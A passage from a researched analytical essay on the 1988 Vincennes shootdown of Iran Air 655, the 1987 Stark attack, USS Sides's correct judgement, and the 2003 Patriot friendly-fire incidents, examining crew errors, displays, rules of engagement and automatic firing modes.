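|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, according to one operator |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet according to one, 7,700 according to another |
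| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet according to one, 10,000 and falling according to another |
| 8 miles, at impact | 13,500 feet | About 7,000 feet, according to one operator |

Some of these memories probably formed after the event. Fogarty noticed that 7,800 feet was the real altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Operators who looked at their screens as the plane fell may have later remembered seeing that number earlier than they did. But this cannot explain the reports of descent made before the launch. According to Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire.

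Fogarty suggested that the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out updates about once a mile, may have given only the distance. Someone who heard "eleven", "ten" and "nine" could easily have taken them for thousands of feet. Or the coordinator may have misread his console and swapped altitude and distance. A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the navy also suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that once the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, his mind fitted the data to that belief. Fogarty asked for more research on stress in such crews, which the navy later sponsored.

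Rogers blamed a mix-up between two aircraft. Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474. Sides had reported the same plane as 4131 over Link 11, the radio network the ships used to share tracks, and Vincennes's computer correctly merged the two tracks and kept the number 4131. Three minutes later, the British warship HMS Manchester used 4474 on the network for a friendly jet more than 100 miles away. As Cox tells it, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the friendly jet.

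In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) compared the recorded data with the witnesses' memories and supported Rogers. Dotterway concluded that the crew's failure to tell two aircraft apart was the most important cause, and that stress mattered less than Fogarty believed.

Part of this is well supported. Flight 655 never exceeded 385 knots before the launch, yet two crew members remembered 445 and 450, and the tapes give the other jet's speed as 448. Fogarty ruled out a track-number problem because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But the number in dispute is 4474, which was assigned to two aircraft, one after the other. The public version of the Department of Defense report omitted the entry about Manchester, so outside readers could not easily see this. The tapes do not show what Rogers looked up, because they did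 not record the actions taken at his console or his adviser's.

The mix-up is a less convincing explanation for the repeated calls that the plane was descending. The tapes show one operator selecting 4474 for five seconds, at 11,900 feet, and the system dropped the number 40 seconds later, probably before those calls began. The coordinator who made most of the calls also testified that he had noticed the change to 4131 when the plane was still more than 30 miles away. The wrong number may have led to the figure of 450 knots, and a slip or a fixed expectation may have led to the calls of a descent.

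Whatever caused the error, the adviser could have caught it by checking a small read-out on his console, where he would have seen the altitude rising. He did not look at it because he trusted the people giving the reports and, as he told the inquiry, "had no reason to doubt them".

### Who fired the missiles

Under the ship's standing orders, only the captain and the tactical action officer could release weapons. Rogers, the captain, turned the key himself. Three seconds later, the anti-air warfare coordinator pressed the button that selected the Standard missile. The missile system supervisor then assigned a guidance radar, asked the coordinator to confirm the order aloud, and pressed "Firing Authorize" at 06:54:19. The first missile launched three seconds later.

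Between 06:52 and 06:54, the coordinator repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, and the console kept displaying a prompt to choose a weapon. While waiting for the coordinator's authorisation, the missile supervisor pressed the guidance radar request button more than 20 times.

The released text of the Department of Defense report does not show whether Vincennes was in Manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM. The passages on the ship's doctrine and on the engagement do not name the Aegis setting, and censors blacked out the first paragraph on doctrine. The sequence of buttons suggests that the ship was not in Auto-Special, because the crew still had to select a weapon and authorise the shot after Rogers turned the key. The report lists only one weapon in an automatic mode, one of the ship's two Phalanx guns, which was on "hold fire". The other Phalanx was out of order.

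People decided to shoot down Flight 655 and carried out the decision, so accounts that present it as an error by an autonomous weapon are wrong. It was a human-in-the-loop engagement in which the captain gave approval, an admiral agreed and two operators exchanged a spoken confirmation. A person also applied the first "assumed enemy" label. The only legible rule by which the computer could apply that label covered aircraft above 55,000 feet flying at 1,150 knots or more.

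Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. This fits Scharre's view that well-written doctrine would have spared the airliner, but only if it relied on the radar's measurements. If the doctrine had permitted fire at any track identified as a hostile fighter, Aegis could have fired on the airliner because the crew had misidentified it as one.

### Crowe's defence and the critics

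Crowe endorsed the inquiry's findings on 18 August 1988. In his endorsement, printed with the Department of Defense report, he held Iran principally responsible for starting the gun battle and for letting an airliner fly into it. He wrote that Aegis had worked as designed and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. Rogers had less than five minutes to act after learning of the threat, and Crowe considered Rogers's decision to fire the only prudent one.

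Crowe acknowledged the crew's errors but did not think them critical. Even without the F-14 label, he argued, Rogers would have had to treat the track as an assumed enemy. An attacker might send a civilian code or none, and might hide in an airway, since airways covered more than half the Gulf. Crowe thought that even the false report that the aircraft was descending probably did not decide whether Rogers fired, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet was already low enough to attack the ship.

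Each of these points is reasonable on its own, but together they leave very little that could have cleared the plane. Crowe argued that Rogers was entitled to suspect it until someone proved otherwise, and added, "The proof never came." But Crowe had already discounted the civilian code, the airway and the climb, so only a radio reply or a sighting could have counted as proof. This standard is close to the navy's wartime rule for defending an aircraft carrier, but Vincennes was applying it beneath a scheduled air route.

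The other officers who signed parts of the report took altitude more seriously. Fogarty called it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Crist wrote that the adviser's last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and issued the adviser a letter of censure for not checking it. Crowe recommended against the letter, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

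Rogers's conduct gives some support to Crist. When the plane was 20 miles away, Rogers already believed it was an F-14 that was closing on him and ignoring warnings, but he waited. When he fired, the main differences were that the plane was nearer and that his adviser now said it was diving. The shorter distance alone might have led him to fire, because he believed his missiles became less likely to hit inside 10 miles. He testified that the descent was one piece of information among many. It is impossible to separate the effect of the distance from that of the reported dive, but Crowe was too confident in treating the altitude error as secondary.

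Cox also reports criticism from officers who thought Rogers had created the emergency himself. Rogers had a reputation for aggressive ship handling and had lobbied for a more active role. That morning he took Vincennes 50 miles from its assigned station, and the destroyer squadron commander countermanded the move. Rogers turned back towards the boats when his helicopter reported gunfire, which Cox thinks was probably a warning burst, and followed them into Iranian waters against standing orders. When Less gave permission to open fire, he did not know where the ship was. Crowe told the press that Vincennes had been in international waters, but later admitted this was wrong.

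Film from a camera team aboard also shows confusion and cheering among the crew. The film is some evidence of poor discipline, but it does not show that noise during the gun battle caused anyone to misread a console.

Rogers had also rearranged the combat information centre for the Gulf. He moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him as an adviser, which left the inexperienced one as coordinator. The adviser also had to report both battles to headquarters by radio, so he had less time to check the air picture himself. Fogarty found that the change had weakened the ship's ability to assess the plane independently. Crist agreed that it had removed a double check, but thought Rogers could not have foreseen this because the arrangement had worked in training.

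Even if Crowe's account of the final minutes is right, Captain Rogers may still be to blame for earlier choices that left him with few good options at 06:53. The inquiry concentrated on the information he had when he fired and recommended no disciplinary action against anyone.

The displays also had faults, as Crowe partly acknowledged. Rogers and his advisers sat before four screens, each 42 inches square, which could show a track's course, speed and label but not its current altitude. Someone had to read that from a smaller console display. The airway was 20 miles wide but appeared as a single line. Rogers treated the plane's position three or four miles off the centre as suspicious because the airliners he had watched before usually kept to the middle.

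After visiting a mock-up of the system, Crowe recommended more work on display design. He wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and the most important data to stand out, so that the captain and his assistants would not have to keep looking from one display to another. He also supported Fogarty's proposals, which included an option to show altitude on the large screen and an IFF gate that would follow the selected track.

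These changes addressed both of the crew's central errors. A moving gate would probably have excluded the reply from the airfield. An "ascending" sign on the large screen, visible to everyone, would have contradicted the shouted reports, including for Rogers, who did not normally use his own read-out. Crowe could consistently maintain that Aegis had worked as designed while asking for a better design, but his recommendations make it harder to argue that the displays did not contribute to the errors.

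### Would more time have helped?

Fogarty estimated that Rogers learned of the threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. Crist estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide, as the plane approached a range of 10 miles. If the plane was attacking, Rogers could not safely wait much longer, because Iran had air-launched Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles.

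At 380 knots, the airliner covered a mile every nine and a half seconds, so another ten miles between the ship and the airfield would have given the crew about 95 more seconds. Crowe attributed the lack of time to geography, which no machine could change. Geography did limit the crew's time in the last few minutes, but the ship was there because Rogers had pursued the boats.

Another minute and a half would probably not have saved the plane. The aircraft stayed labelled as an F-14 for more than three minutes, although the correct IFF code and a rising altitude were available on consoles in the room and checking either would have taken seconds. The information reaching Rogers also got worse with time, because the altitude reports were accurate until 06:53:45 and wrong after that. The captain of Sides, watching the same aircraft during the same few minutes, concluded that it was no threat.

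More time would have helped if someone had used it to check a read-out, or if new evidence had arrived. The airliner would have levelled off at 14,000 feet within a minute or so, but a crew that had not noticed it climbing might have missed that too. A fighter pilot could have identified the plane by sight. The carrier USS Forrestal launched an F-14 from the Gulf of Oman at 06:47, the minute Flight 655 took off, but Vincennes had no fighter overhead that could reach the airliner before it came within 10 miles of the ship.

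## USS Stark, 1987, and USS Sides, 1988: a missed attack and a correct identification

A year before Vincennes shot down the airliner, another American crew in the Persian Gulf made the opposite mistake. On the evening of 17 May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi Mirage F-1 fighter approach and never fired a weapon. The fighter launched two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the ship. Both hit, killing 37 sailors.

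Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the navy's investigation. The public copy of his report (U.S. Navy, 2018) omits his opinions but gives his findings almost minute by minute. Congressional staff spent three days in Bahrain for the House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987), but the four officers under investigation declined on legal advice to speak to them. An analysis in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, gives Sharp's findings more weight because the congressional staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

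### Eleven minutes on the radar

Stark's crew first heard of the Mirage at about 20:00 local time, when it was some 200 nautical miles away. An American AWACS radar plane was following it, and the destroyer USS Coontz relayed its position. At 20:15, Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch it closely. At 20:55, Brindel asked from the bridge why the ship's own radar had not found the aircraft. An operator changed the radar's range setting and the Mirage soon appeared, but by then Brindel had gone to his cabin.

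| Local time | Distance of the Mirage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20:58 | 70 miles | Stark's search radar picks up the aircraft |
| 21:03 | 43 miles | An operator asks to send a radio warning, and Moncrief answers, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | 32.5 miles | The Mirage turns towards the ship, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | 22.5 miles | It fires the first Exocet, and Moncrief notices the turn |
| 21:08 | About 12 miles | It fires the second Exocet, and Stark sends two radio challenges |
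| 21:09 | About 10 miles | Stark locks a fire-control radar onto the aircraft, and both missiles hit |

Moncrief expected the Mirage to fly past. At 21:02, an operator had told him it would pass within four miles, and at about the same time the Mirage's radar locked onto Stark for several seconds. His team was preparing to record data for a routine report on the encounter.

Iraqi pilots had flown 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, but never an American warship, according to the U.S. Naval Institute analysis. Iraq was nearly an ally, and AWACS crews labelled its aircraft "strike support" rather than "hostile". But officers had warned Stark's crew in February that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger, and Brindel had attended another briefing, on recent Iraqi flights, the day before the attack.

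Once Moncrief saw the turn, he had about two minutes to respond. An ensign telephoned Brindel's cabin and got no answer. Moncrief then told the ensign to take over the weapons control console, which nobody was operating, but the ship's second-in-command, who had come in on administrative business, was sitting there and had to get up. A lookout saw the first launch as a bright light on the horizon and at first thought it was something on the surface. He later shouted "missile inbound", and a sailor on the telephone line in the combat information centre heard him, but the warning did not reach Moncrief.

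The pilot thought his target was inside a zone that Iran had declared closed to shipping, where Iraq treated any vessel as hostile. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that American officials' tracking data showed Stark 10 to 15 miles outside it. An earlier radio call might have corrected his mistake, since he was still four minutes from firing at 21:03, but nobody knows whether he was listening to the distress frequency.

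### Why no weapon fired

Stark's Phalanx gun was in standby throughout the attack. Its operator had left for the toilet at 20:50 with a senior technician's permission, but neither told Moncrief. The gun had also been failing one of its tests intermittently, and investigators later traced the fault to a badly connected wire in the circuit that measures the gun's elevation. Brindel knew about the failures but did not report them because his combat systems officer had told him the gun would work in an emergency setting and a replacement part was on order.

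The crew had last fired the gun on 22 March, so its monthly calibration was overdue. They wrongly believed they could fire it for calibration only in an approved gunnery area.

Other defences were not ready either. Nobody had armed the chaff launchers, so a sailor had to go on deck to arm them. This took about 45 seconds, and he finished just before the first missile hit. The automatic aircraft-tracking equipment was out of order. The operator of the console that detected enemy radar signals had turned off its audible missile alarm because it sounded too often and distracted him from his other work. Stark's anti-aircraft missiles could have attacked the Mirage but not the Exocets, and nobody ordered them fired.

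Brindel believed the ship was at a higher state of alert than Moncrief did. Three days earlier, when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of Coontz, a more alert crew had asked it to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned towards the ship, so this does not prove that Coontz would have survived an attack. But the crew could take all of these steps without the captain deciding that the aircraft was hostile, and none would have harmed an innocent pilot.

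### What automatic fire would have done

The *Proceedings* analysis suggests that Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if Moncrief had put it on automatic and turned the ship broadside to them. The missiles came from about 30 degrees off the port bow, near the edge of the area the gun could cover, and a 60-degree turn to starboard would have brought them directly abeam. They arrived 20 to 30 seconds apart, so the gun would have engaged them one at a time.

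The wiring fault and the missed calibration make it less certain that Phalanx would have stopped the missiles. According to the same analysis, Phalanx searches for targets even in standby, yet there is no sign that it detected either missile. Stopping even one would have helped. Sharp found that the first Exocet, which did not explode, did more damage than the second because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship.

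Because of the gun's short range, putting it on automatic at 21:05, when the Mirage turned, would have carried little risk in open water, but someone had to notice the turn first. Protecting a crew that had noticed nothing would have required keeping the gun on automatic beforehand, perhaps for weeks at a time. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, and American helicopters and escorted tankers were often close by. United Nations figures printed by the U.S. Naval Institute (1988) list 169 ships attacked in 1987, nearly one every two days. A gun kept on automatic would therefore often have been active near friendly ships during attacks, as Jarrett's was when it hit Missouri in 1991.

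Automatic fire at longer range would have been far more dangerous. Suppose an American ship automatically fired at any aircraft that flew towards it, came within 20 miles and ignored a challenge. That rule would have been too late for Stark, because the Mirage fired its first missile from 22.5 miles. A 30-mile rule might have worked, but it would have covered far more harmless traffic. If only one in ten of the earlier Iraqi missions had met its conditions, the ship would have shot down 33 jets from a friendly country before it met an attacker. The rule would also have covered airliners whose pilots were not listening to the distress frequencies, and Flight 655 would have met all its conditions.

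Stark would probably have been safer that evening with a working Phalanx on automatic, but a missile battery on automatic would have caused a disaster sooner or later, probably before 17 May.

### Permission not to wait

Brindel could lawfully have acted sooner under the rules of engagement. They gave a commander the right and the duty to protect his ship against an imminent attack, set out graduated steps for an aircraft that did not answer, and included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended Brindel on the ground that he was sailing under strict rules meant to avoid a diplomatic incident, but the rules were less strict than this suggests.

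But as the *Proceedings* analysis argues, having authority is different from being expected to use it. Brindel's superiors worried about mines and political embarrassment, and shooting down a friendly Iraqi jet would have been seriously embarrassing.

The navy changed the rules within four weeks of the attack. Admiral Crowe later wrote in the Department of Defense report on Vincennes that the new version "clarified" captains' authority to act on signs of hostile intent. Superiors stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. Censors blacked out parts of the old rules, so outsiders cannot measure the whole change, but the published parts suggest that emphasis changed more than legal power.

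The emphasis still mattered. Sharp had criticised Brindel for failing to provide "combat-oriented leadership", and every captain who came to the Gulf afterwards knew what had happened to Brindel's crew. Crowe wrote that commanders constantly had in mind their duty to defend their ships early. A captain in Rogers's position had a recent example of the harm that waiting could do, but no such example for firing too soon.

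A second consequence affected airline pilots. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article on the rules, the United States reissued its notices to airmen and mariners in September 1987, warning that aircraft could now be at risk from American defensive measures if they failed to identify themselves when asked. The warning gave a ship's crew more reason to treat silence as suspicious. Cox writes that nobody knows whether Flight 655's captain received the notice.

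After a day of battles with Iran in April 1988, President Reagan widened the rules of engagement again, allowing navy ships to engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant ships. This drew American ships closer to Iran's small boats, but it does not explain why Vincennes opened fire on them on 3 July. Cox notes that the boats were not attacking a merchant ship at the time. Rogers asked for permission to fire because he thought they were about to attack his own ships.

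The revised rules made it easier to justify shooting down an aircraft that had not attacked, but they did not require a ship to fire. On 2 July, the cruiser USS Halsey, operating under these rules, challenged two Iranian aircraft by radio, and both turned away. The next day, the captain of the frigate USS Sides, under the same rules, watched Flight 655 and saw no reason to fire.

### What Sides saw

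Commander David Carlson had taken command of Sides a month earlier. On 3 July, his ship was about 18 miles from Vincennes, and the Link 11 radio network gave him much the same picture as Rogers had on the large screens. The fullest account of what Carlson did comes from a U.S. Naval Institute case study of Vincennes, which draws on a 1992 interview with him.

Carlson first heard the airliner described as an F-14, because Vincennes had labelled it as one. He asked whether Sides had the aircraft on its own radar, and it did, at about 3,000 feet and 350 knots. His crew had detected no radar signals from it, and it was not answering radio calls. He then ordered a fire-control radar pointed at it. In his experience, Iranian military pilots turned for home when a ship did this, but the aircraft kept coming. When he looked again, it was higher and faster.

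He told his surprised tactical action officer that the aircraft was not a threat. It was climbing and slow for a fighter, it was giving off no radar signals, and it was well within range of Sides's missiles. He also knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship.

The climb was the most useful evidence, because Sides's own radar had measured it and it made an attack run less likely, though it did not rule one out. The lack of radar signals also made an attack less likely, but an attacker can keep its radar off and rely on another aircraft for targeting. The failure to react to the fire-control radar was ambiguous, because the pilot might have been unable to detect the beam or determined to attack.

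Precedent was the weakest of Carlson's reasons. Moncrief could have said just as truthfully on 17 May 1987 that no Iraqi jet had ever attacked an American warship. American intelligence also considered it possible that Iran had adapted its F-14s to carry anti-ship weapons, although Cox says there was no evidence that it had. Carlson's judgement was still better founded than Moncrief's, because Carlson checked the aircraft's behaviour twice, while Moncrief put off the warning and missed the Iraqi jet's turn.

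Carlson judged the aircraft harmless but, by his own account, still thought it was an F-14. Cox writes that he recognised it as an airliner, which Carlson's account contradicts. Specialists elsewhere in his combat information centre correctly identified it as a commercial flight from its transponder code, at almost the same moment that Vincennes fired. Carlson learned of their identification only afterwards.

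### What Sides did not pass on

Carlson was astonished to hear Vincennes announce that it would shoot at 20 miles. He rechecked the evidence and found that the aircraft was still climbing, now at about 7,000 feet. Then he began to doubt himself, because Vincennes had Aegis and an intelligence team, and he assumed that Rogers knew something he did not. According to Crowe's account, Rogers also had tactical command of Sides that morning, which may have made it harder for Carlson to object.

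About three minutes passed between the announcement and the launch. Carlson could have reported in a few seconds that Sides saw the aircraft climbing, but he did not. He also did not ask for a fresh check of the IFF reply, as he admitted in *Proceedings* in September 1989.

According to the case study, the navy's report to the International Civil Aviation Organization found that only one warning was unmistakably meant for the aircraft. Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the launch, leaving even a pilot who heard it little time to respond.

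Nobody can say whether Rogers would have listened to Carlson. An officer in the room with Rogers had already suggested, without effect, that the track might be a commercial aircraft. But Carlson would have given him an independent radar measurement from another ship before the false reports of a descent began. That might have led someone on Vincennes to check the aircraft's altitude.

### Carlson's criticism and the replies

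Carlson wrote in a 1989 article that Vincennes had been consistently aggressive for a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. Other officers called the ship "Robo Cruiser". Carlson guessed that its crew wanted to prove what Aegis could do in the Gulf.

He later gave an example from 2 June. Vincennes had moved in close to an Iranian frigate that was lawfully searching a merchant ship, and ordered Sides to take up a position behind the frigate. Captain Robert Hattan, Carlson's predecessor, still commanded Sides and protested that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters released Sides from Vincennes's control and told the cruiser to back off. Hattan confirmed the account. Rogers's book dated the encounter to 14 June and presented Rogers as the cautious one. Rogers accepted that the date was wrong when he was questioned for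 the case study.

Carlson also told the investigators that the ships had enough information to prevent the shootdown if they had handled it properly. He complained that the official report never dealt with this. In his view, blaming him for staying silent would have meant blaming Rogers for starting the fight and then Admiral Less for approving it. He offered no direct evidence for this guess about motive.

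Rogers replied that he had gone north to bring his helicopter back under the protection of his missiles. But according to the case study, the helicopter could fly away three times as fast as the ship could approach, and his missiles already covered it. Rogers gave Navy Times another reason, that he lost contact with the helicopter beyond 15 miles. He denied trying to create a problem and continued to deny entering Iranian waters.

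Crowe defended Rogers before a House committee in July 1992. He called charges of a cover-up "patently false", but also testified that the boats turned towards Vincennes at 09:42 local time, a minute after Rogers received permission to fire. That timing supports Carlson's claim that the cruiser was pursuing the boats rather than answering an attack.

The replies were stronger on the air picture. Crowe had argued in 1988 that a climbing aircraft could still attack, and the aircraft was heading almost directly over Vincennes rather than Sides. Carlson also spoke with hindsight and had reason to defend his own silence. But the recorded data confirm the climb and the civilian code, and he had little to gain by admitting that he might have helped prevent the deaths.

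### Time and equipment

| | Stark | Vincennes | Sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar contact to first missile impact | 11 minutes | Under 8 minutes | Under 8 minutes |
| Main source of the air picture | Frigate's radar and AWACS reports | Aegis | Frigate's radar and the link to Vincennes |
| Judgement of the aircraft | Harmless | Attacker | Harmless |
| What it was | Attacker | Airliner | Airliner |

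Stark had more time than Sides but did worse. Its crew had followed reports of the Mirage for nearly an hour before their own radar found it, while Sides correctly identified its aircraft in a few minutes. Most of Stark's extra time didn't help because nobody treated the Mirage as a problem to solve. Time became decisive only after Moncrief saw the turn, when another minute might have let him fire the chaff.

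Sides also had an easier task than Vincennes. Carlson was not in a gun battle, and a mistake would have put him in less danger. His success shows that a crew under less pressure had enough time to identify the aircraft, but it does not prove that Rogers's crew could have done as well.

Better equipment does not explain the difference either. Stark and Sides were frigates of the same class, and Vincennes had a much more capable radar than both. All three crews had the crucial measurement on a display. Stark's showed the Mirage turning, and those on the other two ships showed the airliner climbing. But a working Phalanx might have saved lives on Stark, and the crew might have left the missile alarm on if it had given fewer false warnings.

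The data link let Carlson follow events from 18 miles away, but it also brought him the mistaken F-14 label. Because he knew how good the cruiser's equipment was, he trusted that label over his own correct identification.

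## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the computers in American Patriot batteries labelled friendly jets as incoming missiles, an error that sailors had made themselves when they mislabelled an airliner on Vincennes. The batteries shot down two of the jets. The first shootdown killed both crew members of a Royal Air Force Tornado. An American F-16 then fired on a Patriot battery without hurting anyone, and later the second shootdown killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet.

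Two soldiers sit side by side at screens in a Patriot battery's truck-mounted control station. One, an officer, makes the decisions, and the other helps identify tracks. Several batteries report to a battalion command centre, where a tactical director sees their tracks and gives them orders.

### A mode designed for nuclear war

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a small step beyond older air defences, but its automatic mode has a different origin. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley, who took part in studies of Patriot before the army fielded it in 1984, that the firing logic came from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles. The army deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s.

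Safeguard needed a person's permission to begin, but its computer then ran most of the battle. That was reasonable for a system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace. Early studies suggested that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the program handled ambiguous tracks badly. The army at first told units not to use the mode, but kept it available for a possible Cold War emergency.

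From 1988, the army upgraded Patriot to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles, which fall too fast for a crew to direct every step of an engagement. Crews therefore switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley heard anecdotes of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot hit one, and the army came to rely on automatic mode.

In 2003, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, the system had no assigned role against aircraft. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In both shootdowns, the crews believed they were firing at a missile.

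### The Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet at 02:48 local time on 23 March, just after it had begun its descent. The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry. The investigators had the wreckage, the flight data recorder, and statements from British and American witnesses.

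The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile. Its programmers had made this profile very broad to cover the many types available worldwide, so a jet descending towards its base could fit it. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. An Aegis captain could have rewritten such a rule before sailing, but, as *Army of None* points out, Patriot crews could only choose among a handful of modes whose rules others had written years before.

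The missing IFF reply was one of the computer's criteria for labelling the track a missile, so it was not independent evidence for that label. A crew that sees a missile symbol and then hears that the track has not replied might still take these as two separate signs of an attack. The inquiry found that a valid encrypted (Mode 4) reply would have prevented the Tornado from appearing as a missile.

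The Tornado probably failed to reply because its IFF set had lost power, a fault that the cockpit did not always display. Ground crew had checked the set before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. The crew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could follow it only if they knew about the fault. Early news reports that they had failed to switch the set on were wrong.

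All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. This left the battery with only one electronic test for identifying friendly aircraft. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though they may have made no difference that night, since a transponder without power could not have replied in either mode.

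The battery could not easily consult anyone else because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The neighbour had voice and data links to headquarters, but the crew that fired could not see the wider air picture on their own screens. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had understood that picture better. According to *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* (McCarthy, 2013), a central weakness was that the battery had no independent way to identify an aircraft once Mode 4 failed.

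The pilot's route was also in dispute. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the Tornado had apparently missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft re-entering Kuwait, but the later inquiry found that it had followed the published speed and height procedures. Those procedures did not account for the Patriot batteries' locations or the area their missiles could reach.

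A short delay might have saved the aircraft. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have changed the Tornado's label as its flight path changed. But the crew could not know this, and waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile. Their training had also taught them to engage early and trust the system. CENTCOM's investigation found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

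### Which mode the battery was in

People often cite the Tornado as the victim of a weapon that fired by itself, partly because of confusion over the word "autonomous". FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but linked this to the missing communications equipment. The Ministry of Defence likewise used "autonomously" to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, which a battery can do in either firing mode.

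Hawley offers better evidence for automatic fire, tracing both shootdowns to the army's decision to switch Patriot to automatic and assume that nothing more was needed. The Defense Science Board also described the way crews operated Patriot as "largely automatic". But these accounts describe general practice, and the evidence about this particular shot points to a human decision. The British summary states that the crew launched the missile. It also suggests that a delay by the crew would probably have saved the Tornado, which makes little sense if the battery was about to fire without them. According to *Army of None*, the person who "made the call" was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

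Both descriptions may be right. Hawley writes that the batteries involved in the later F/A-18 shootdown were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. If that setting covered only ballistic missiles, a battery could fire on those automatically and still need approval to fire on an anti-radiation missile. The official findings don't include the Tornado battery's setting, but the battery most likely needed a person's approval to fire and received it. If so, there was a human in the loop, and an officer approved the computer's mistake.

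### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado shootdown, an American F-16 pilot near Najaf in Iraq fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot radar and hit it. According to the Defense Science Board, the attackers believed it was an enemy battery. The crew in Kuwait had feared an Iraqi anti-radiation missile the night before.

Officials did not know at the time whether an IFF failure had played a part (Associated Press, 2003). Some pilots blamed the Patriots. One F-16 pilot, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, complained that the batteries "were locking us up on a regular basis", meaning that their radars seemed to be aiming at friendly jets. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* also says that a Patriot had targeted the F-16. If so, the battery's mistake may have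 caused the pilot's. The pilot had even less chance to check than a Patriot crew did, because a missile could already have been on its way.

No automatic weapon chose the target here. The pilot's warning equipment detected a radar, and a person judged it hostile and fired.

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted crews to take a second look before firing, but they also wanted the speed of automatic mode against ballistic missiles. As Hawley explains, units left the batteries in automatic and put their launchers on standby. The computer could then select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

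| Firing mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires only if the crew authorises the shot |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires on a track that meets its conditions unless someone stops it |

While the launchers are on standby, the firing mode makes no practical difference. But if the system is in automatic mode and a hostile track is already on the screen, an order to make the launchers ready will cause it to fire a missile.

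Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a bombing mission, flying one of two Hornets. The jets passed near the Karbala Gap, a narrow approach to Baghdad where intelligence officers had predicted missile attacks with chemical warheads. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, an E-3 radar plane tracked the Hornets and reported them as friendly. Patriot tracked them too but listed them as unknown, because nobody had matched its tracks with those from the E-3.

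A Patriot battery then reported an Iraqi ballistic missile to the battalion's command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also reported the missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the unit under its protection. According to CENTCOM's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile.

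The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and within seconds the system launched two missiles. Hawley thinks the director wanted only to prepare for a shot, and either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure.

CENTCOM's summary differs. According to the Post, it says the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which suggests a deliberate decision to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details. Hawley's account of how the launch happened is more convincing, because CNA also describes an order to activate the launchers followed by an automatic engagement. CENTCOM may have called this a launch order because it led to a launch, but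 the director's intention is harder to establish.

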